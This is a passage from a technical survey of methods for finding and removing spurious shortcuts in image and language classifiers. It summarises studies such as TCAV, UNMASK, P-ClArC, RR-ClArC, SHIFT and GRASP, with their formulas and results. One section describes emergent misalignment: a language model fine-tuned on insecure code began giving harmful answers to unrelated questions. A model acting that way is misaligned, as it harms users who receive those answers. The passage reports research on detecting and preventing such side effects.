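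Concept directions gave fewer false alarms but depended entirely on choosing the right concept. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it struggled with the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between the normal and spurious models. Another method they tried cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, so nobody has to name them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

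Training data attribution also depended on a good guess. For a test image with the cue, the most influential training images for the spurious model included more images with the cue. But someone would have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. A standard check on this kind of explanation counts how many of the influential images belong to the test image's class. The spurious model did better on that check, which could increase a developer's confidence in the model.

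### What people concluded

The researchers then showed dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated each model on the same scale from 1 to 5, with one kind of explanation or none. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
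| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the spurious cue and saw concept scores gave the model that relied on the cue a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know about the cue.

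Uninformed participants who saw no explanations rated both the normal and the spurious model 4, while those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the spurious model a point lower. These explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models the same rating, so the images did not help them tell the two apart.

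### Information that people cannot see

People may fail to notice a shortcut either because the explanation contains no trace of it or because they can't recognise the trace. In response to the 2022 study, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replaced the person with a trained classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

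On a set of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right for 98.7% to 100% of heatmaps, depending on the cue. It did almost as well on heatmaps of images that came from unrelated classes and didn't contain the cue, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps. On a set of flat shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was 72% to 83%. The classifier did worse with concept explanations than with heatmaps on nearly every test, but still better than chance.

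The heatmaps contained information that people missed, but the classifier had been trained on dozens of models with the same cue. A developer who doesn't suspect a watermark can't train such models, so the experiment doesn't provide a ready-made detector for unexpected shortcuts.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested SSIM on artificial heatmaps and found that pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal, close to the 1.000 for a perfect explanation. The 2022 study's SSIM scores are therefore weaker evidence than its user study, which didn't depend on them.

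### When the explanation looks right

Even a perfect explanation can't reveal that a model relies on a cue if that cue is missing from every image the user examines. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who downloads a horse classifier trained by someone else. The training data contained copyright tags, but the user's few photographs don't. The classifier labels these photographs correctly, and its heatmaps highlight the horses. The user therefore approves the classifier, which later labels a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

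Their remedy, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), keeps what the approved explanations relied on and weakens everything else. It looks for new weights that change the explanations of the user's images as little as possible while making the network less sensitive overall. For a weight *w* on the output of a neuron with activation *a*, a simplified version of the problem is to minimise:

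E[a²] · (w − w_old)² + λw²

E[a²] is the average squared activation over the user's images, and λ sets the strength of the pruning. The first term penalises changes to explanations the user has approved, and the second penalises sensitivity of any kind. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

w = w_old · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

Suppose λ is 0.1. A neuron that responds to horses and has an average squared activation of 4 keeps about 98% of its weight. A neuron that responds to tags and has an average squared activation of 0.01 on the untagged photographs keeps about 9%, even if nobody knows that it detects tags.

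Pruning individual neurons works poorly if the same neurons respond to both the horse and the tag. Suppose neuron A's activation is *h + t* and neuron B's is *h − t*, where *h* is the strength of the horse signal and *t* the strength of the tag signal. Both are active on ordinary horse photographs, so pruning them separately leaves the tag's effect in place. A second version, PCA-EGEM, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary on the user's images, and prunes along those directions instead. A and B are always equal on those images because they contain no tags, so pruning removes the difference between A and B and leaves *h* in both neurons.

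Linhardt and colleagues gave the user a small dataset without the cue, then measured accuracy on test data in which either none or all of the images in every class contained it. On both image and text data, the pruned models relied much less on the hidden cue. Their accuracy was more stable, especially on data with the cue, and pruning beat several alternative methods.

EGEM can repair a model without anyone finding out what was wrong with it, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is missing from the user's small dataset. If that dataset has no photographs of foals, for instance, pruning may weaken the features the network uses to recognise them.

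### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

The main response to these failures is to treat every explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis and test it by changing the cue, as with the copyright tag. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, using the example of a neuron in a translation system. In their invented training set, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form in Spanish might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Both interpretations fit all the training data, so only sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not can show which is correct.

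Lee and colleagues note that intervening on one internal feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same intervention can have different effects on similar inputs. They describe a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Editing the input avoids having to interpret internal features, but the edit must not change anything else that matters.

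*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this approach to text classifiers. Its candidate cues come from a language model rather than from explanations of the classifier, so it mainly tests the second half of the reply, which is whether interventions can separate cues the classifier uses from cues that are merely in its data.

The main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). UNMASK proceeds as follows:

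1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. An example is "the second sentence contains a negation".
2. The program runs each pattern on 5,000 examples and tests whether it predicts a label. Patterns must pass again on held-out examples, and the ten highest-scoring distinct patterns go forward.
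3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. The classifier must choose that wrong label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code checks the removal, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. The program measures how far the probability of the associated label falls after the edit. A pattern counts as used if the average drop exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

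On MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, 625 proposals led to ten patterns. BERT and RoBERTa, two common language models, used nine and six of them. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 2.86 means the odds of the label are 2.86 times as high with the pattern as without it.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop in BERT, points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
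| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

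The fourth row is the clearest example of a cue in the data that one model uses and another doesn't. RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed when GPT-4o removed the cue, although RoBERTa had the same training data as the model that uses it.

BERT may well use the pattern in the last row, even though the pattern didn't pass the test. Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples for it, and by their own calculation, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop was also larger than for two patterns that passed. The row is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for their argument that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue.

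UNMASK also found words in film reviews, such as "excellent" and "terrible", that strongly predicted the label. By this measure, BERT used none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test across two datasets. BERT may still use sentiment words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words still expressed it and could lead to the same prediction.

Interventions can show that a model uses a cue, but someone still has to judge whether the cue is a shortcut. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 points, the largest effect of any pattern. UNMASK lists these words as a spurious feature, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

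A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one pattern.

UNMASK's discoveries only partly address the problem of unsuspected cues. Researchers had published the word-overlap and negation shortcuts in MNLI by 2019, years before GPT-4o, which may have learned about them from that work. The CivilComments results are more encouraging. UNMASK found terms such as "Muslim" and "black" for six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked, without access to those annotations. A simpler method that counts single words found only insults. Neither method can find a cue it cannot express, such as a writing style that no short line of code can capture.

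The patterns also helped repair models, because the code that describes a cue can sort the training examples into groups. On HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test data by at most 1.2 points. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Retraining the final layer with the word-counting patterns reached 68.2% at best. With another repair method, however, the word-counting patterns did better than UNMASK's, at 69.3% against 66.0%, so finding more of the cues didn't always lead to a better model.

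## Correcting a biased model with what the explanation showed

UNMASK's repairs only work for cues that a short line of code can describe, which excludes many of the cues that heatmaps and clusters expose, such as a recurring pose or a mannequin's head.

Developers can delete the affected examples and train the model again. But Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this also discards whatever was useful in those examples, and that retraining a large model from scratch can take a lot of computation. Most repairs therefore keep the data and use the explanation to change the model or how it is trained. These repairs differ mainly in what a person has to supply.

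### Penalising attribution to irrelevant parts

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the parts of each training input that should not matter. They then add a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

Here *x_nd* is pixel *d* of image *n*, and *p_nk* is the predicted probability of class *k* for that image. *A_nd* is 1 if the person marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if the pixel changed slightly, so it is a simple kind of heatmap. λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full loss also has the usual penalty on large weights.)

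Suppose every horse photograph contains a copyright tag, and a small model computes its horse score as *w_h* × horse + *w_t* × tag, with both signals equal to 1. The weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) both give a score of 3, so they fit the labels equally well. If the penalty uses the gradient of this score, which is *w_t* for the tag, it is 4λ for the first pair of weights and zero for the second, so training moves towards the model that ignores the tag.

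Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. A network trained without the penalty relied on the square and did badly on the test, but adding the penalty restored most of the lost accuracy. They also proposed a version for developers who have no markings. It trains a series of models, penalising each for using the inputs that earlier models relied on, and an expert then chooses among them.

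The method's main drawback is that it needs a mask marking the cue in every affected image. It also assumes that the cue occupies a specific part of the image. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues tested the penalty on a standard image network, VGG-16, using test images that all contained the cue. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 91.2% for collars in celebrity photographs, which the network used to predict hair colour, and from 43.5% to 49.6% for a timestamp added to photographs. It stayed at 49.8% for X-rays that the team had brightened. Brightness affects every pixel, so the mask had to cover the whole image, and the penalty discouraged the network from using the bones as well as the brightness.

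### Penalising attribution to identity words

In text, a list of words can replace the masks. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained classifiers to detect toxic comments while penalising attribution to words that identify a race, gender or religion:

loss = prediction error + α · average attribution to the listed words

Wang and colleagues excluded slurs and insulting references from the word list, because those can be legitimate evidence of toxicity. They chose α, the strength of the penalty, on validation data by balancing accuracy against a measure of unfairness. Earlier work had chosen it by accuracy alone and found that the penalty could make both accuracy and fairness worse. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to this difference. To choose α their way, developers need validation comments labelled by the group they mention,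 in addition to the word list.

The table shows their results for BERT on comments that mention Black or white people, using Integrated Gradients for attribution. Without the penalty, accuracy was 78.97%. With two groups, each gap is the difference between the groups' rates.

| Measure of unfairness, in points | Without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in toxic comments missed | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98% |
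| Gap in harmless comments flagged | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| Change in predicted probability when the group is swapped | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37% |

The largest gap shrank by three quarters, while accuracy fell by one point. But two smaller gaps grew, even though the team had chosen the penalty's strength separately for each measure. Developers who want to reduce all four gaps would need a single setting that does so, and these results don't show that one exists. With other attribution methods, the penalty also consistently reduced the gap in missed toxic comments.

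The word list did not need to be complete. For gender, a list of five pronouns worked almost as well as the full vocabulary of 222 words per gender.

Training a model against an explanation can also make that explanation less useful for checking the model. After Wang and colleagues penalised attention, the weights that a language model uses to combine information from different words, attention became much worse at identifying biased predictions. Deleting the identity words and checking how the output changed still identified them. A clean heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the bias has been fixed if the model was trained to produce clean heatmaps.

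### Marking the right reason instead

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that marking the evidence for a label is easier than listing everything a model might wrongly use. They add that if developers already know the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler than penalising the model for using it.

They also object to adding the two losses together. If the prediction error pushes a weight up and the penalty pushes it down by the same amount, the weight doesn't move. Their method therefore alternates between two updates, using an extra linear layer placed between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that classifies them:

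1. Update the whole network to reduce the prediction error.
2. Black out everything outside the marked region and record the features that the network extracts from what remains.
3. Extract features from the full image and pass them through the extra layer. Update only that layer, so that its output resembles the features recorded in step 2.

The third step minimises KL(softmax(*f*(*x* · *e*)) ‖ softmax(*m*(*f*(*x*)))), where *f* is the feature extractor, *m* is the extra layer and *e* is the mask. The softmax turns each set of features into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets are.

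In one test, the network had to distinguish two species of blue bird that differ mainly in beak size, using 60 training photographs with the beaks marked. In another, it had to tell drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round heads. Tao and Shokri then added squares to the training images, with colours or positions that revealed the class, and left them out of the test images.

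| Accuracy on clean test images | Labels only | Ross-style penalty | Alternating updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, no planted squares | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Birds, planted squares | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |
| Foxes and cats, no planted squares | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Foxes and cats, planted squares | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |

The bird results are weak evidence about shortcuts, even though they look best. The squares did not measurably lower the accuracy of the network trained on labels only, so the gain of 18 points mostly shows that marking the beaks helps when there are only 60 photographs. The drawings, with 1,000 training images, are a better test. There, the squares lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by almost 24 points. The alternating updates recovered about half of that loss, but accuracy was still 17.5 points lower than the same method achieved without squares.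 Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a model to use only the marked evidence.

By one estimate, marking a region costs about 3.6 cents per image, compared with 1.2 cents for a label. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a small dataset, but the annotator must know where the evidence is, and signs of lung disease are harder to locate than a bird's beak.

### Removing a concept direction

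Anders and colleagues avoid masks by working with the network's activations. A person only has to say which images contain the cue, and SpRAy's clusters can supply a first draft of those labels. The repair, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for images with and without the cue, all from the same class.
2. Compute the concept direction *v* from the two sets with a linear classifier, in this case a support vector machine, and scale it to length 1.
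3. Compute *z*, the average activation of the images without the cue.
4. Insert a new layer that applies the following formula to the activations *x* of every image:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

The product *vᵀx* is the amount of *x* that lies along *v*. The formula replaces that amount with *vᵀz*, the typical amount for an image without the cue, and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. After the new layer, every image has the same value along *v*, so the later layers can no longer use that value to tell images apart.

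For example, a layer might have two neurons, where the first responds to the real cue and the second to a watermark. An image with a watermark has activations *x* = (2, 5), and the average image without one has *z* = (1, 0.5). The table compares a correct direction with one that is partly wrong.

| | v = (0, 1) | v = (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of x along v | 5 | 5.2 |
| Amount of z along v | 0.5 | 1 |
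| Change to x | (0, −4.5) | (−2.52, −3.36) |
| Result | (2, 0.5) | (−0.52, 1.64) |

With the correct direction, the watermark signal falls to its normal level and the real cue stays at 2. With the tilted direction, the repair damages useful information, lowering the real cue from 2 to −0.52, and leaves part of the shortcut in place, with the watermark signal still more than three times its normal level.

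The tilted direction also alters images that never had a watermark. The correct projection leaves an image with activations (2, 0.5) unchanged, but the tilted one changes them to (1.64, 0.02). Anders and colleagues state the assumption that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to *v*, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

### Why the direction can be wrong

A direction can separate two sets of images well without pointing from one set to the other. Suppose a watermark raises the activation of only the second of two neurons, while lighting raises or lowers both together. A classifier can detect the watermark more reliably if it subtracts some of the first neuron's activation from the second's, because this cancels the lighting's effect. Its direction then includes the first neuron, although the watermark doesn't affect that neuron.

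Dreyer and colleagues use a different calculation, which they call a signal-CAV (CAV stands for concept activation vector, another name for a concept direction):

v ∝ Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here *a(x)* is the activation for image *x*, *t* is 1 if the image has the cue and 0 otherwise, and bars denote averages. Up to a constant factor, this is the average activation of images with the cue minus that of images without it. The lighting cancels out if it is similar in both sets.

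The team checked the directions by adding known cues to images and measuring how the activations changed. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For VGG-16, the signal-CAVs had a similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, while the directions from support vector machines and similar classifiers stayed below 0.6. Yet for three of the four cues, heatmaps of the different directions looked equally convincing, so developers can't rely on a sensible-looking heatmap to judge whether a direction is accurate enough to remove.

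### From ImageNet to skin images

Anders and colleagues applied the whole process, from detection to repair, to ImageNet. Inspecting the clusters for all 1,000 classes by hand would have taken too long, so they ranked the classes by how cleanly the heatmaps split into clusters, comparing the spread between clusters with the spread within them. They then inspected the top-ranked classes. Their finds included a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

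The ranking of clusters by distinctness was only a guide, because the two most distinct clusters for "swimming trunks" contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare chests, and it appeared only when the team clustered relevance scores from a deeper layer.

One of their two repairs, the augmentative A-ClArC, added the cue to images from every class and continued training, so that the cue no longer predicted any one class. They could paste a watermark onto other photographs, but to add something like a mannequin's head, they shifted the network's activations along a concept direction. They then tested each cue by pasting it onto every validation image. With the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, the accuracy of an ordinarily fine-tuned network collapsed, while the repaired one reached about 50%. The repair also clearly helped with the Chinese characters, but hardly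 with the watermark on garbage trucks, which had little effect on either network.

The other repair was the projection, which needs no further training. Most of the ImageNet tests are circular because Anders and colleagues added *v* to the activations, then showed that a projection along *v* removed it. Such a test would succeed for almost any *v* that affects the output. They recognise the problem and use heatmaps to argue that *v* represents the intended cue. A test on coloured digits is more convincing because they put the colour into the images. The projection improved accuracy on these digits, while projecting along a random direction made it much worse.

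Such a repair could matter for diagnosing skin cancer. In ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, colourful plasters appear only next to harmless moles. A classifier that has learned this association could classify a cancer as harmless because there is a plaster beside it. The team trained VGG-16 on this collection and reached a test accuracy of 82.15%.

Adding the plaster direction at a deep layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. These averages are over training images, many of which show moles. The projection brought both back to within 0.01 of their original values. Adding the direction therefore has a strong effect on the diagnosis, but the restoration is circular in the same way as on ImageNet. For real plasters, the evidence is heatmaps for three sample images, in which relevance moved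 from the plaster to the mole. A stronger test would have been to paste plasters next to cancers and count the diagnoses that changed.

The projection worked less well on Adience, a collection of faces, where a network that classified gender relied on shirt collars as a sign of a man. The team had too few women with collars, so they computed the direction from men only. It also picked up uncovered ears, and in pictures of women it mistook long hair and a pearl necklace for collars. At the deepest layer they tested, the repair had these effects:

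| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong predictions that became right | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Right predictions that became wrong | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell after the repair. The network had been right for 94% of faces, so the small percentages in the bottom row apply to many more people. If errors were evenly divided between men and women, then for every 1,000 faces the repair would correct about three wrong predictions and make about six correct ones wrong.

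Anders and colleagues don't expect the projection to make a network generalise better, because the network's weights can't adapt to other features. They see the projection's main strength as giving a fairer estimate of how well the network performs without the cue.

### Penalising sensitivity to a direction

Dreyer and colleagues combined the two ideas in Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). It penalises the gradient, as Ross and colleagues do, but along a concept direction instead of over a set of pixels:

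penalty = (∇ₐ f(a(x)) · v)²

TCAV uses the same dot product to measure sensitivity to a concept. The activations still contain information about the cue, but the later layers learn not to respond to it. Developers must freeze the layers up to the one where they computed *v*, because further training could otherwise change the direction that represents the cue.

The team tested it on the collars, timestamp and brightness described earlier, and on a message they hid in the least significant bits of skin images, where people can hardly see it. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images without and with the cue.

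| Cue | No repair | Projection | RR-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 68.7% / 43.5% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 68.5% / 62.6% |
| Collar | 93.7% / 82.8% | 56.6% / 60.8% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

The projection did as well as the penalty on the brightness and the timestamp, and the repair itself needed no further training. But it ruined the classifier on the collar task. Another network, EfficientNet, dropped from 84.2% to 19.7% accuracy on clean skin images after the projection, even with the better-aligned signal-CAVs. RR-ClArC never failed this badly, but it did lower EfficientNet's accuracy on clean images in the collar task from 96.6% to 92.0%.

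The penalty can also apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamp to pictures of a fish, the tench, but a network also needs similar features to recognise a digital clock. Projection reduced accuracy on clocks and related classes because it removed the direction for every class. Penalising only the output for "tench" preserved accuracy on the related classes.

RR-ClArC still needs labels that mark which images have the cue. It increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with about 73% for the penalty on pixels.

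### Letting a teacher judge edited images

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, proposed a repair for which nobody has to mark the cue or describe it. It uses counterfactual images, which are realistic edits of a training image that change the classifier's answer. For an image *x* and a different target class, the search can be written as:

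x′ = argmin distance(x, x′), over realistic images x′ that the classifier assigns to the target class

This resembles the search for an adversarial example, but a generative model keeps the result realistic, so that the edit shows a recognisable change instead of faint noise. The repair then runs in a loop:

1. Generate counterfactuals for images in the training data.
2. Show them to a teacher, who decides which class each edited image really belongs to.
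3. Add the edited images to the training data with the teacher's labels.
4. Train the classifier further and repeat.

In the cats-and-dogs dataset from the worked example, only 10 cats had a watermark and only 10 dogs lacked one. The smallest edit to a cat image that makes the watermark model answer "dog" is adding a watermark. The teacher says the animal is still a cat, so the edited image joins the training data as another example of the rare cats with watermarks. Adding 480 of these images, and 480 of dogs with the watermark removed, brings all four groups to 490 images. The watermark then matches the label only half the time, so it is useless as a shortcut.

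If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, the classifier has probably used something relevant. The teacher's answers therefore also help evaluate the model. Bender and colleagues found that a score based on these answers tracked true test performance better than validation accuracy did. They tested the method on images with planted cues and on microscope images of tissue.

The teacher can be a human expert or another model. A model is much cheaper, but it must not rely on the same shortcut, or it will accept the misleading edits. A human may struggle if the edit is subtle or the diagnosis is hard. The method also depends on the generative model. If it was trained on the same biased photographs, it may turn the cat into a dog whenever it adds a watermark, and the teacher's answer then doesn't show which change mattered.

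### Switching off named features in a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) brought this kind of repair to language models in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so a person can judge individual features instead of edited examples. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender and profession predicted the label equally well. SHIFT then has three steps:

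1. Use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's output.
2. Have a person look at texts that activate the most influential features, and mark the features that are irrelevant to the task, such as one for female pronouns.
3. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

If feature *i* has strength *f_i(x)* and direction *d_i*, the last step changes the activations from *a(x)* to:

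a′(x) = a(x) − Σ f_i(x) · d_i, summed over the marked features

The person doesn't need biographies of male nurses or female professors, as they would if they were computing a direction from labelled examples. After the team switched off the gender features and retrained the final classifier on the same biased data, the classifier identified professions about as accurately as one trained on balanced data.

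The weak point is that a person has to name the features, and one that looks like "female pronouns" in the texts they read may also carry information about nursing. The SAE may also lack a separate feature for the shortcut, which leaves nothing to switch off. Finally, the person must recognise which features are unwanted, which is easy for gender when the task is about professions but harder for a cue that nobody expected.

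### Reading the shortcut from the weight change

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need anyone to name the shortcut in advance. It addresses side effects of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset. In a well-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the examples gave an educational reason for the same kind of code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is the malicious persona running through the examples, not the code.

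Their method, GRASP, builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a simple change Δ*W* to be added to each weight matrix. It trains the model twice:

1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. Break each Δ*W* down into its singular vectors. These express the change as a sum of patterns, each of which reads from one direction *v* in the layer's input and writes to one direction *u* in its output. Keep only the strongest pattern, *uvᵀ*.
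3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every training step, remove that pattern from the gradient *g*:

g ← g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ

For example, suppose the strongest pattern reads from the first input and writes to the first output, so that *u* and *v* are both (1, 0). If the gradient matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), then *uᵀgv* is 5, and the corrected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2). The model can still learn everything else from the training example. It also keeps the original weights' effect along this pattern, which projection or SHIFT would remove.

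The strongest pattern will be the shortcut only under certain conditions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task spreads its effect over many directions, and that the shortcut's push is much larger because the original model did not expect it. If the average push has size *s* for the shortcut and *t* for the task, and the task uses *r* directions equally, they prove that:

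overlap ≥ 1 − 2t / (s√r) − a noise term that shrinks with more data

An overlap of 1 means the method has found the shortcut exactly. If the shortcut's push is four times as large as the task's and the task uses 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9, apart from noise. If the pushes are equal and the task uses four directions, the guaranteed minimum is zero. More data doesn't raise that minimum, because it reduces only the noise.

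The team tested GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They compared it with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), an earlier method that removes concepts chosen by people from the activations during training. The harmful answers in the table exclude incoherent ones. The task score is the share of completions with a security flaw, because the dataset teaches the model to write code with such flaws.

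| | Harmful answers | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, variant with fewest harmful answers | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed the measured side effect and kept nearly all of the task performance. The team also tried blocking a direction computed from answers that a judge had labelled as harmful or harmless. That reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.6% after one pass, but the rate rose to 3.3% after two. GRASP's zero rates of harmful answers come from 800 answers to only eight questions, so they don't rule out harmful answers to other questions.

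In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced the rate of harmful answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as after normal fine-tuning. Removing the direction from the activations while the model was running lowered the rate to 0.3%, but made the model refuse far more questions and follow the medical style much less closely.

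The third dataset, financial advice from Reddit, has a more ordinary kind of bias, with 70% of the posts leaning politically to the right. Normal fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it only to 0.397. The financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 with normal fine-tuning. The original model had scored 1.69, so both methods made the advice worse on this measure.

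The method finds a direction without labels, but the developer still has to judge whether that direction is a shortcut. Every weight change has a strongest pattern, and for a narrow task that pattern could be the task itself. GRASP would then block what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the singular vectors and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them. In all three experiments, they knew which side effect to look for and chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, so the results don't show how well a developer could make that decision about a bias nobody had suspected.

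## Measured effects on test accuracy

Most results for these repairs come from the researchers who proposed them, on datasets they chose. Delzer and Bender instead applied five repairs to the same biased networks. Three use explanations: the projection P-ClArC, the gradient penalty RR-ClArC, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), in which a teacher judges edited images. The other two, group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), use only group labels, which identify each image's group. Earlier standardised comparisons of repair methods gave mixed results, and ordinary training sometimes did as well as the methods meant to improve on it. Delzer and Bender knew of no earlier comparison that included RR-ClArC or CFKD.

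### Nine cases with very small groups

The comparison uses five image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
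| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images, so two of the four groups each hold only 1% of the data. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other is split 98 to 2, which leaves one very small group. Every version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a small group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles has only 1,507 images, and its groups are less uneven. Delzer and Bender used it unchanged, which brings the total to nine cases.

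Each case used one ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch, and all five repairs were applied to it. The test sets for Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17 have groups of equal size and contain between 1,600 and 19,400 images.

### Repairs that use only group labels

Group DRO's objective, which replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group, can be written as:

minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of E_g[L(θ; x, y)]

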